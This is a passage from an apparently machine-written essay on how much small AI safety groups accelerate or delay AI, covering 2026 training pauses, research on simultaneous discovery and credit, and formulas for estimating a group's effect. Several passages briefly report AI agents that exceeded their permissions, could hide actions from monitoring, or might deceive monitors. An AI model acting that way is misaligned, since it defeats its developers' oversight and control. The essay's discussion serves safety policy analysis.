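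Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its permissions. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI. The successor therefore came at most seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1, and at most about three if OpenAI had meant to release it at the end of October.

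Anthropic's delay in November was different because no safety incident caused it, according to Amodei, who put the delay at six weeks or more (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would not begin pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until January at the earliest. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed stronger safeguards than the company had. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the lost time.

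Anthropic postponed a larger model until its protections caught up, which is close to what ARC Evals had proposed in 2023. But it did this nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Anthropic's case suggests that a written promise matters less than whether the people in charge think at the time that a pause's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Campaigners had called a protest at Anthropic for 19 November, the day its shares began trading and 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic had probably decided on the delay before the protest, though the dates alone might suggest that the protest had worked. It had originally meant to begin pre-training in November, and by the end of the month it had already moved dozens of engineers to new teams.

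### Whether outside work prepared the response

None of the known triggers for the 2026 pauses was a campaign. But safety groups may still have influenced the pauses by spending years preparing the companies to respond as they did.

Astra is the strongest example for this argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, both during development and before release. OpenAI had written this rule in advance, and it slowed work on Astra once the model seemed likely to reach that level. The framework is the type of policy that ARC Evals had proposed. Altman described the August pause in similar terms, writing in a post quoted by SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

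If that rule caused the delay, it held Astra back by at most 27 days, from 7 August, when OpenAI slowed work on it, to 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing it. OpenAI might also have written such a rule without ARC Evals. It had a team working on catastrophic risks by October 2023, and the British government was asking companies for their safety policies before its summit. But officials may have asked partly because safety groups had given them the idea.

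Safety researchers had also developed ideas that OpenAI used after the attack. Redwood had argued for years that companies should treat their own models as possibly untrustworthy and monitor them, so OpenAI already had an approach to use when the crisis led it to tighten its monitoring. But OpenAI's own researchers had also studied how to monitor a model's reasoning, and the company already watched many of its training runs this way. It would probably have extended the monitoring after July even if Redwood had never existed, perhaps more slowly or with less attention to models that try to deceive the monitor.

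Outside groups are more likely to have influenced decisions about when training could safely continue than decisions about securing the systems. Any company whose software had broken into another firm would have shut down the affected systems and repaired them, with or without an AI safety movement. It is less obvious that the company would have held back its largest training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave. That decision depends on believing that a model's aims, and not only its security flaws, can be dangerous.

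OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, 25 in total. Suppose OpenAI would have paused for 20 of those days just to secure its systems, and paused for the other five because of ideas it would not have had without safety groups. If progress at other companies cancelled half of that five-day delay, the timeline shift for the world would be about −2.5 days. This is a rough estimate, and the 20 days and the half are invented, but the two pauses together lasted less than a month, so anyone who credits the groups with a month of delay would have to explain where the rest came from.

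Rivals probably canceled a good part of the effect of Anthropic's delay. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on one broad measure of capability in November and was slightly behind on another. OpenAI responded to the delay by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people, rather than by postponing a training run.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to attribute, because people from the safety community founded and run the company. Someone who counts them as part of that community can credit it with the delay, but must also count whatever acceleration Anthropic has caused by competing with OpenAI since 2021.

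### Embedded evaluators

The clearest effect outside groups had on the companies in 2026 was a new form of inspection. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called for companies to record cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to open the worst ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The six days METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI were a first attempt at such an investigation.

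On 12 September Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, promising that Anthropic would have outside evaluators work inside the company rather than visit after an accident. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. American bank regulators similarly keep examiners at the largest banks all year. In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei called for a law requiring such evaluators and giving them the same access as employees.

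OpenAI had announced its own version by mid-November, which Zvi called "somewhat embedded". In December, Zvi still described it in *AI #197* as at least some form of the idea. How embedded the evaluators are matters because those who see only what the company selects can miss what it has overlooked, and OpenAI had overlooked its agents' messages for weeks.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs. They also had no power to make OpenAI stop training during the repairs.

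Small safety groups could have more influence if the companies ever agree on a common pace. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure that pace (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). Companies would publish their models' perplexity after pre-training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Fu and colleagues used it to compare H3 with transformers. OpenAI published its own figures and called on other companies to do the same.

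Rivals would have little reason to trust such figures without an independent check, because a company could test on a favourable text or leave out its best model. A group such as METR could run the tests for everyone. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, METR was offering to help with pacing by late November. A few dozen people could then affect the schedules of several large companies at once, but only after those companies or their governments had agreed to a limit.

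## Base rates from science, AI research and psychology

No dataset records how often small safety groups speed AI up or slow it down. The six cases from MIRI to the pauses of 2026 can show that an effect is possible and roughly how large it might have been, but they are too few to show how often to expect one. The nearest evidence comes from research on other questions. Historians and economists have asked how soon somebody else would have made a given discovery, computer scientists have traced which ideas made language models more efficient, and psychologists have measured how much people exaggerate their share of joint work.

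### Simultaneous discovery

Two people quite often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases and argues that an invention becomes inevitable once the knowledge it needs exists, regardless of who is working on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he claimed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining.

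One of Merton's examples resembles MIRI's policy of secrecy. The eighteenth-century physicist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, and other people later made many of the same discoveries. He found the law of electric force about 12 years before Coulomb published it, and the law of electrical resistance about 46 years before Ohm did. His silence didn't stop either discovery, but it may have delayed Ohm's law by decades and Coulomb's law by much less.

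The lists count only discoveries made more than once, so they can't show how common such discoveries are. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, admitted a related gap. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many people have to work on a problem before somebody is likely to solve it. He warned that if a funder cut the number of people working on a problem to one or two, its solution might be anything but inevitable.

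*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, gathers studies that start from all the research in a field instead. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten over the whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database before publishing, and more than one team had been working independently on 2.9% of the proteins. American patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, about 0.02%.

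Suppose that p is the chance that somebody else publishes an idea in any given year, and that it stays the same. The chance that nobody has published the idea after t years is then

(1 − p)^t.

If p is 2 to 3%, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years. An average paper is therefore much harder to replace than Ogburn and Thomas thought. But an average paper changes very little, and important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the protein with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median protein. Clancy supposes that p might be 10% for an important idea, which would mean a 12% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years.

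In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He checked whether anyone else had independently described or tried to build a version that could plausibly have worked. In 105 cases (55%), somebody had, and in 72 cases (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close. These rates are far higher than Clancy's. The law professor Mark Lemley suggests a still higher rate in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, where he writes that almost all significant technologies have two or more nearly simultaneous inventors. Potter had to judge many cases himself, and his list couldn't include important inventions that everybody missed.

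For a safety group, the most useful part of this research is Clancy's guess that progress depends most on particular people when an important idea didn't look important beforehand, because few others will be working on it. This is close to the "right early" reply to Christiano, and it fits the early history of the AGI companies. Potter's results are weak evidence against it. The overall rate of multiple invention on his list was high even though the list includes inventions whose importance people recognised only later, but he didn't calculate a separate rate for those.

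Ideas about language models probably remain singletons for less time than either of Clancy's figures implies. If a competitor would have had an even chance of matching OpenAI's work on RLHF within one to two years, p was between about 30 and 50% a year. The industry has grown a great deal since then, so p is probably higher now for any idea with an obvious commercial use.

Isolation can make it less likely that others will soon duplicate a discovery. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact and developed different specialities. Clancy cites Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. A group that thinks differently from the rest of its field may likewise find things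 the field would miss for decades. MIRI's fear was reasonable in that respect, although it had only a handful of excellent mathematicians, far fewer than the Soviet Union.

### The deaths of leading scientists

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Because the deaths had nothing to do with how the research was going, they probably caused any later change in the collaborators' work. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% on average and didn't recover. If output equaled progress, each collaborator would have lost 18 to 29 days of progress a year.

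That is a large effect for one person to have on colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the field slowed down. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at whole subfields. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, and identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Software then grouped papers into subfields by their subject matter. For every subfield that lost a star, the economists found similar ones whose star had lived, and calculated

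effect = (change in subfields that lost a star) − (change in matched subfields).

Subtracting the second change removes trends that would have affected both groups anyway, such as a general rise in the number of papers.

Papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell sharply, while papers by everybody else rose. Azoulay and colleagues put the average rise at 8.6% in a working-paper version of the study. Most of the new work came from people outside the subfield, who drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to produce highly cited papers. The economists concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They found little sign that the stars themselves had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out, although close collaborators with similar influence sometimes did so after the star's death.

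On this evidence, removing even a very successful researcher changes who works on a subject and which approach they take, but may do little to reduce the total amount of work. If a safety group vanished, AI might similarly advance at the same speed in a slightly different direction. The comparison is loose because papers and citations don't measure how soon a discovery arrives, and because Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work. Frontier AI now looks more like particle physics than like the small subfields of biology. AGI research in 2010 differed from both, because there was no large group of outsiders ready to take it over.

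### The origins of algorithmic progress

AI researchers have tried to measure how much particular ideas contributed to progress, usually as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computing power to reach the same performance, its gain is 10. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They estimated the transformer's gain at about 7, with a plausible range of 3 to 46. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average pace of those years.

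In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, because their effects partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for things they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

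They found the likely explanation when they compared models of different sizes. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of the computing power C. It falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28,

so a thousand times as much computing power makes the advantage about seven times as large. Extended to the budgets of 2023, this gives the transformer a gain of 352. Another 3.7 comes from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule, which tells developers to increase the amount of training data as fast as the size of the model. All the other tested changes add only 2.6. Measured by logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, the Chinchilla rule for 16% and everything else for 12%.

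The percentages are less exact than they look. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond that size. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the two largest changes always accounted for most of it. They ran no tests on training data quality, and stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became important. They also cite an argument that the original figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high.

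*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited large models and describes an extreme version of this. If C now stands for a model's capabilities, T for the computing power spent on training and A for the quality of the algorithms, then

C = min(A, T) × T.

With A at 50 and T at 10, capabilities are 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms, while doubling T raises capabilities to 400. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected models to grow. In that case, with less computing power they would have come up with different ideas, but perhaps not many fewer.

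### Who had the ideas

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide a list of ideas that definitely helped, or that developers at least adopted widely. The table adds each idea's origin, according to the papers that introduced it. The first two gains in the table are for 2023 budgets.

| Idea | What it does | Origin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | lets a model compare all tokens directly | Google | 352 |
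| Chinchilla rule (2022) | balances model size and data | DeepMind | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | uses only part of the network for each token | Google | about 2 |
| Adam (2014) | adapts the size of each training step | universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | under 2 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | under 2 |
| SwiGLU (2020) | changes how the network transforms its signals | Google | small |
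| Rotary encoding (2021) | tells the model the order of tokens | Zhuiyi Technology, a small Chinese company | small |
| Cosine schedule (2016) | shrinks the training steps over time | University of Freiburg | negligible |

Four of the eight ideas came from Google or DeepMind, three from universities and one from a small company. None came from a small safety group. This count is rough, since someone could easily split or merge the entries, and it is weak evidence that such groups contribute little. If safety groups had produced 1% of all useful ideas, a sample of eight would still have a 92% chance of including none of theirs. A count of zero is statistically compatible with a true share as high as about 30%.

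People interested in safety have made some peripheral contributions. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, introduced GELU with another academic. OpenAI used GELU in its early GPT models, and SwiGLU later replaced it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective whose founders included people worried about AI, helped popularise rotary encoding by testing it and writing about it. Both contributions had small measured gains, and companies had several alternatives to each that worked almost as well.

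The count also leaves out the decision to spend more on training. Over the decade that Ho and colleagues studied, the computing power used for the largest models grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while efficiency grew by a little over four. The safety-minded researchers at OpenAI who measured how models improve with size had their main effect on that spending. They appear in accounts of efficiency gains only because their 2020 paper advised developers to use too little data, a mistake that DeepMind's Chinchilla rule corrected. The count also omits RLHF because it made models more useful without making their initial training more efficient.

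If a few ideas account for most progress, the share-of-effort argument is weaker evidence against a small group having a large effect. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, about as many as work at an average technical safety group. But the argument is a better guide to the typical group, because most ideas contribute almost nothing. Suppose each group has one idea, and one idea in a thousand brings AI forward by 300 days while the others have no effect. The average effect is 0.3 days, but 999 groups out of 1,000 would be right to say they had none.

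A large gain may shift the timeline only slightly if others would soon have made it. The transformer may have equaled years of average progress, but researchers in Montreal had introduced attention in 2014, and others were building on it. If somebody else would have arrived at a similar design by 2018 or 2019, Google's team brought it forward by a year or two at most.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with model size may look unimpressive in a small model, so researchers need a lot of computing power just to recognise it. A safety group of nine people with a modest budget is therefore unlikely to find an idea as important as the transformer, and badly placed to know if it has. When a small experiment shows little benefit, as with H3's new layer in a hybrid model, the result is less reassuring than it appears.

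### Claims about joint work

Psychologists have found that people exaggerate their share of joint activities. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples who was responsible for 20 activities, such as making breakfast, cleaning the house and causing arguments. Husbands and wives separately marked a line that ran from "primarily wife" to "primarily husband". In 27 of the couples (73%), the two spouses' claims added up to more than 100%. Spouses also remembered more examples of their own contributions than of their partner's, and those whose memories were more lopsided tended to overclaim more. Suzanne Thompson and Harold Kelley found a similar bias in couples in 1981.

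Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley (2016), in *Many Hands Make Overlooked Work*, asked whether people overclaim more in larger groups. They found that people did, both in surveys of academics who had co-written articles and business students in study groups, and in two experiments in which the researchers set the group size. They explain that each member of a larger group has more of other people's work to overlook. Asking people to think about the other members' contributions first reduced the bias, which supports that explanation over the simpler one that people are bad at judging small percentages.

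A little algebra shows how far this can go. Suppose that n people did equal amounts of work, and that each of them counts their own work fully but only a fraction w of everybody else's. Each will claim a share of

1 / (1 + w(n − 1)),

and all the claims together come to n / (1 + w(n − 1)). If w is 0.5, two people claim 133% between them and ten people claim 182%, but the total never reaches 200%, however many people there are. Each person overestimates their own share by a factor of at most 1/w.

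Overlooking half of what others do can at most double a group's estimate of its own importance. A group responsible for 0.1% of progress would believe it was responsible for 0.2%, which would change few decisions. To reach 1%, it would have to overlook about nine tenths of the others' work. This could happen because frontier companies now publish little of what they do. A safety researcher knows her own paper well but doesn't know about the dozens of unpublished experiments at OpenAI that may have reached the same result. If overlooking others' work explains overclaiming, safety groups should overestimate themselves more as the companies become more secretive.

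These studies asked about shares of responsibility, which have to add up to 100%, whereas counterfactual effects can add up to more or less. If two people are both needed to lift a piano, each can truthfully say that it would have stayed on the floor without them. If five people lift a piano that needs only three, none of them can say so. A donor and a founder could therefore both be right that a company would not exist without them, even though their claims add up to more than 100%. No study seems to have asked small organisations to estimate their effect on a whole industry and then checked the answers, so these studies are a much better guide to the direction of the mistake than to its size.

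### Blame and fear

Ross and Sicoly found that people overclaim responsibility for causing arguments as well as for making breakfast, so vanity isn't the only cause. Presumably people also remember their own part in a quarrel better than the other person's. A safety group could therefore overestimate the harm it does for the same reason that it overestimates the good.

Fear may add to this, as 307th argued about researchers who withdraw from AI. A group that would never forgive itself for bringing a catastrophe closer has reason to keep a paper private even if the chance of harm is only 1%. It can sensibly take that precaution without overestimating its effect. But new employees see the precaution without the reasoning, and may infer that the ideas are powerful. Something like this may have happened on Kwa's team at MIRI.

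Other motives encourage underestimation. A researcher who wants to publish a method, or to take a well-paid job at a frontier company, will find it convenient to believe that somebody else would have done the same work a month later. The safety researchers who developed RLHF had a similar interest in a low estimate of its effect, and people who never worked on it gave higher estimates. The psychological case for overestimation is therefore strongest for groups that campaign or withhold their research, since a large effect justifies what they are doing, and weakest for people whose work helps to build AI, since a large effect would make them partly to blame for speeding it up.

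### The choice of cases

Any history of influence begins with a biased sample. People write about MIRI's secrecy, RLHF and the founding of OpenAI because something happened, or because somebody publicly feared or hoped that it would. A group that published a few papers, changed nothing and closed when its grant ran out does not become a case study. Suppose that 4 of the roughly 70 technical safety groups active in 2025 had noticeably changed the pace of AI, and that all 4 were among the six best known. Someone who studied only those six would find an effect in two thirds of them, when the true rate across all the groups was about 6%.

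Some influential cases must also be missing from the record. We know how DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel because journalists and a biographer asked. Other introductions may have mattered as much but gone unrecorded. A company that took a useful idea from a safety paper also has no reason to announce it. But groups without much effect almost certainly outnumber these hidden successes, so the famous cases probably make influence look more common than it is.

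The table of ideas has a similar problem, because it contains only methods that somebody published and others adopted. It omits ideas that failed and methods that frontier companies have kept to themselves since around 2022.

The studies of scientists' deaths mostly avoid the difficulty, because the economists chose star scientists by their achievements while alive, without looking at what happened to their fields afterwards. A researcher could do the same for safety groups by listing all those that existed in 2015 and following each one, including those that closed unnoticed.

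## How a group can estimate its own effect

A group that has to decide this month whether to publish a paper can't wait for a study of every safety group since 2015, but it can estimate its own effect in hours or days if it writes down its assumptions. Suppose a group of 30 researchers studies how to monitor AI agents, on a budget of $10 million a year. Suppose also that 10,000 people do research at frontier companies, and that the industry invests $500 billion a year and increases this by 77% annually. These numbers, and any others in this example without a named source, are assumptions that a real group should replace with its own.

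### The group's share of the research

Let n be the number of researchers in the group and N the number at frontier companies. Let r be the part of the group's output that is relevant to capabilities, and m the value of that part compared with the same amount of work by an average frontier researcher. A year of the group's work then brings AI forward by about

365 × (n / N) × r × m days.

If all 30 people worked only on capabilities and were average at it, r and m would both be 1. The group would be 0.3% of the workforce and would bring AI forward by 1.1 days a year. But most of its work is on safety. If a tenth of its output is relevant to capabilities, the effect falls to 2.6 hours a year. If the group's insight also makes that tenth worth 30 times as much as average work, the effect rises to 3.3 days a year.

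The disagreement about small groups is mostly about m. Christiano assumed in 2021 that it was not far from 1, but under the "right early" reply it could be much larger. A value of 30 isn't absurd, since Christiano's later estimate of his own work at OpenAI implies roughly that value if ten thousand people were advancing AI at the time. But he worked inside the company, where his ideas were much more likely to be used than an outside group's.

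A group considering a large m can check it by working out the combined effect if every similar group had the same m. About 600 people did technical work at safety organisations in September 2025, enough for 20 groups of this size. With m at 1, the 20 groups together would bring AI forward by about two days a year. With m at 30, they would bring it forward by 66 days a year, as much as 1,800 average frontier researchers would, with only a tenth of the groups' output. An effect that large is hard to believe for the whole field, though an m of 30 could be true of one exceptional group.

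In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the London AI safety company Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution as marginal, the contributions will quickly add up. By the same check, 20 contributions of 2.6 hours each add up to only about two days.

The formula probably gives too high a figure for any given m, because it treats progress as proportional to the number of researchers. People working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. If the speed of research grows only with the square root of the workforce, adding 0.3% to the workforce adds only about 0.15% to the speed. Research is also only one source of progress. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* guessed that it accounts for less than 30% of progress toward advanced AI, with the rest coming from better chips, experience with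 products and a growing supply of trained people. Together, the two corrections reduce 3.3 days to about half a day.

### Extra investment

A group can also speed AI up by making people want to invest in it, for instance with an impressive demonstration. Suppose that investment grows by a fraction g each year and that the group raises it permanently by a fraction x. Investment then reaches every later level t years early, where (1 + g)^t = 1 + x, so

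t = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g).

With x at 3% and g at 77%, t is 0.052 years, or about 19 days. But 3% of $500 billion is $15 billion. That is in the range Christiano accepted for ChatGPT, and far more than a monitoring group should expect to cause. If the hypothetical group's demonstration raised investment by $50 million a year, or 0.01%, t would be about an hour and a half.

The estimate depends as much on the growth rate as on the money. If growth were 20% instead of 77%, a lasting 3% rise would bring the schedule forward by 59 days, because the industry would have taken that long to reach the higher level by itself. The same sum could therefore move the schedule much more in a slump than in a boom.

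Conjecture argued that small early gains compound into large ones. In its example, a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion, which grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if all other investment has grown at the same rate, the extra is still the same percentage of the total, and total investment reaches each later level the same number of days early as it did at the start.

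Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued in the comments that if capabilities grow exponentially, a gain shortens timelines by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make it, and compounding adds nothing to that. Conjecture had illustrated its argument with a graph in which a "slight" early improvement brought catastrophe much closer. Shah pointed out that the improvement in the graph shortened the remaining time by between a third and a half. He thought that achieving anything like it would require getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and that more equations would not be a good use of its time.

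Another commenter wondered whether early gains would matter more if growth were faster than exponential, as it might be if AI speeds up its own development. They would, but Shah's rule still holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. For example, if dC/dt = kC² and capabilities C would become infinite after ten years, a 1% gain today saves 36 days, the time the field would need to make that gain itself. The same 1% gain nine years from now would save less than four days.

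The 19 days are an upper bound if money isn't the only thing that limits progress. A company with 3% more to spend may have to wait for a chip factory to expand or new staff to learn their jobs, and some experiments take months whatever the budget. Christiano offered a rough conversion in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He found it very plausible that making today's AI look a year more advanced would move the final date up by only half a year, because the other processes behind progress also take time and speed up less.

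He was describing gains in AI itself and listed rising investment among the slower processes, so applying his conversion to money is questionable. If it does apply, 19 days becomes nine or ten. A lasting rise of 2 to 5%, the range he discussed for ChatGPT, becomes 6 to 16 days, close to the one to two weeks he guessed at the time. Both guesses are his, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

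A researcher at AI Impacts, a small group that studies the history and future of AI, agreed with Christiano's best guess but gave a reason for doubt. Progress might follow a trend that depends only on time, so that a lull follows a large advance. Or advances might accumulate, so that a large one brings all later dates forward. The group's first look at data on AI and other technologies suggested that progress continued at its usual rate after a large advance, which would mean that the advance gains the whole year, not half of it. The researcher called this work "super preliminary" because the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. A cautious group could calculate its effect twice, once counting half of the time gained and once counting all of it.

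### Ideas that somebody else would find

If a group is worried about one particular idea, its share of the workforce tells it little. It can instead multiply three numbers: the chance p that the idea matters to a frontier company, the time W until someone else would find it, and the part f of progress that waits for it in the meantime. The expected shift is

p × W × f.

This calculation shortens the five-condition one for a leaked idea by combining truth, usefulness, leakage and adoption into a single probability, p. Suppose the monitoring group finds a cheap way to make agents notice their own mistakes. It gives the idea a 5% chance of mattering, expects others to take 12 months on average to find it, and guesses that a tenth of progress would be held up without it. Multiplying the three gives 0.06 months, or about 1.8 days.

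People easily get W wrong by using the typical wait instead of the average. If there is an even chance each year that somebody else finds the idea, half of such ideas will be found within 12 months. But some will take four or five years, which raises the average to about 17 months. With W at 17 months, the expected shift is 2.6 days.

A group is most likely to forget f, the part of progress that waits. Conjecture cited chain-of-thought prompting as a delay that had drastically slowed AI. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found the method a few years before it became widely known. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputed nearly all of this, arguing that the method became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that companies had already discussed it many times. If so, the wait, W, was long, but f was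 close to zero, so the delay hardly changed when more capable AI arrived. Conjecture answered that Google had since used the method in training its strongest model, and that more impressive models also attract investors sooner.

### Rare large effects

A group should also estimate the effect of unlikely events, such as an employee leaving to found a company or a demonstration persuading a government to start its own project. A 1% chance of bringing AI forward by 90 days has an expected effect of 0.9 days. When m is 1, that is eight times the effect of a year of the monitoring group's ordinary research.

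| Estimate | Assumed inputs | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| A year's research, all on capabilities | 30 of 10,000 researchers | 1.1 days |
| A year's research, mostly on safety | a tenth of it relevant | 2.6 hours |
| The same, with unusual insight | relevant part worth 30 times the average | 3.3 days |
| One demonstration to investors | lasting rise of 0.01%, growth of 77% | 1.5 hours |
| One idea | 5% chance of mattering, 12 months, a tenth of progress | 1.8 days |
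| One rare event | 1% chance of 90 days | 0.9 days |

The rows overlap, so the group shouldn't add them up. For instance, an idea that a company uses is already part of the group's research. The table is more useful for deciding where to be careful. On these assumptions, the group could publish most of its routine work without much thought and use the time saved to consider the one surprising idea and where its staff go next.

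Nobody can tell a 1% chance of a rare event from a 0.1% chance by introspection, and at 0.1% the estimate in the last row falls to about two hours. A group can check its estimate by imagining many groups in the same position. If 70 technical groups each had a 1% chance every year of shifting AI by 90 days, they would cause about seven such shifts in a decade. A group that finds seven implausibly high should lower its own estimate, unless it can name something that makes it unusual.

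### Work that a company would have paid for

Replaceability applies to safety work as well as to capabilities. An economic argument for this has become more common since the attack on Hugging Face. Safety work has commercial value because an AI that harms customers brings lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation. A company that wants to make money will therefore spend on safety until another dollar would earn just as much if spent on capabilities. If a safety group gives away work the company would otherwise have bought, the company can put some of the savings into capabilities, and the world gets about as much safety work as before.

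Suppose a company had planned to spend $100 million on monitoring its agents, and the 30 researchers publish $10 million worth of the same work. The company spends $90 million on monitoring and moves the other $10 million elsewhere. The group has made no difference to safety, but its side effect on pace is tiny, because a lasting addition of $10 million to a total of $500 billion is worth about 18 minutes.

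People who use this argument don't usually conclude that safety work is pointless, and there are good objections to that conclusion. A company has a commercial interest in preventing only some dangers. It will pay to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but it has much less reason to study a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. People who care about the second kind of danger may also do ordinary safety work differently, looking for the cause of a failure when the company would be satisfied if the failure no longer showed up in tests. Budgets also don't adjust as smoothly as the argument requires, and a good free tool can even lead a company to spend more on monitoring, because each dollar achieves more. The argument is strongest for work that a company's own team would have finished within a few months.

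Another version replaces the company's budget with public alarm. Incidents worry companies and governments, and the worry leads to more safety work. That work reduces incidents, and the worry fades. The level of effort therefore stays roughly steady, like the temperature in a room with a thermostat. A group that prevents a visible incident removes the reason for the safety work that would have followed, and might even delay a treaty.

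The pauses of 2026 give this argument some support, since incidents led to most of them. If better monitoring from an outside group had stopped OpenAI's agents in June, the company might not have paused any training in August, and the group would have sped OpenAI up slightly by making it safer. But a group can't count on an incident being both frightening and harmless. Methods for controlling AI also take years to develop, so they may not be ready in time if nobody works on them until the public is alarmed. The argument also stops applying once AI is capable enough that a failure would be a catastrophe rather than a warning.

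### Credit when several groups contribute

All of these estimates use counterfactual effects. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that such estimates go wrong when several parties are involved. Suppose that two safety groups persuade a company to delay a model by ten days. One found a dangerous ability in the model, and the other had influence with the company's board. Neither could have succeeded alone, so the counterfactual effect of each is ten days. Together they claim 20 days of delay, although only ten happened.

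If instead both groups had found the danger and both knew the board, either could have caused the delay alone. Each group's counterfactual effect is then zero, because the delay would have happened without it, and neither gets credit for the delay.

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid both results. One imagines the groups joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds when it joins, and takes the average. If v(A) is the delay that group A would achieve alone, v(B) the delay that B would achieve alone, and v(AB) the delay they achieve together, then A's share is

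½ v(A) + ½ (v(AB) − v(B)).

When A and B are both necessary, v(A) and v(B) are 0 and v(AB) is 10, so A's share is five days. When either one is enough, all three values are 10, and A's share is again five days.

| | Counterfactual effect of each group | Shapley value of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups are necessary | 10 days | 5 days |
| Either group is enough | 0 days | 5 days |

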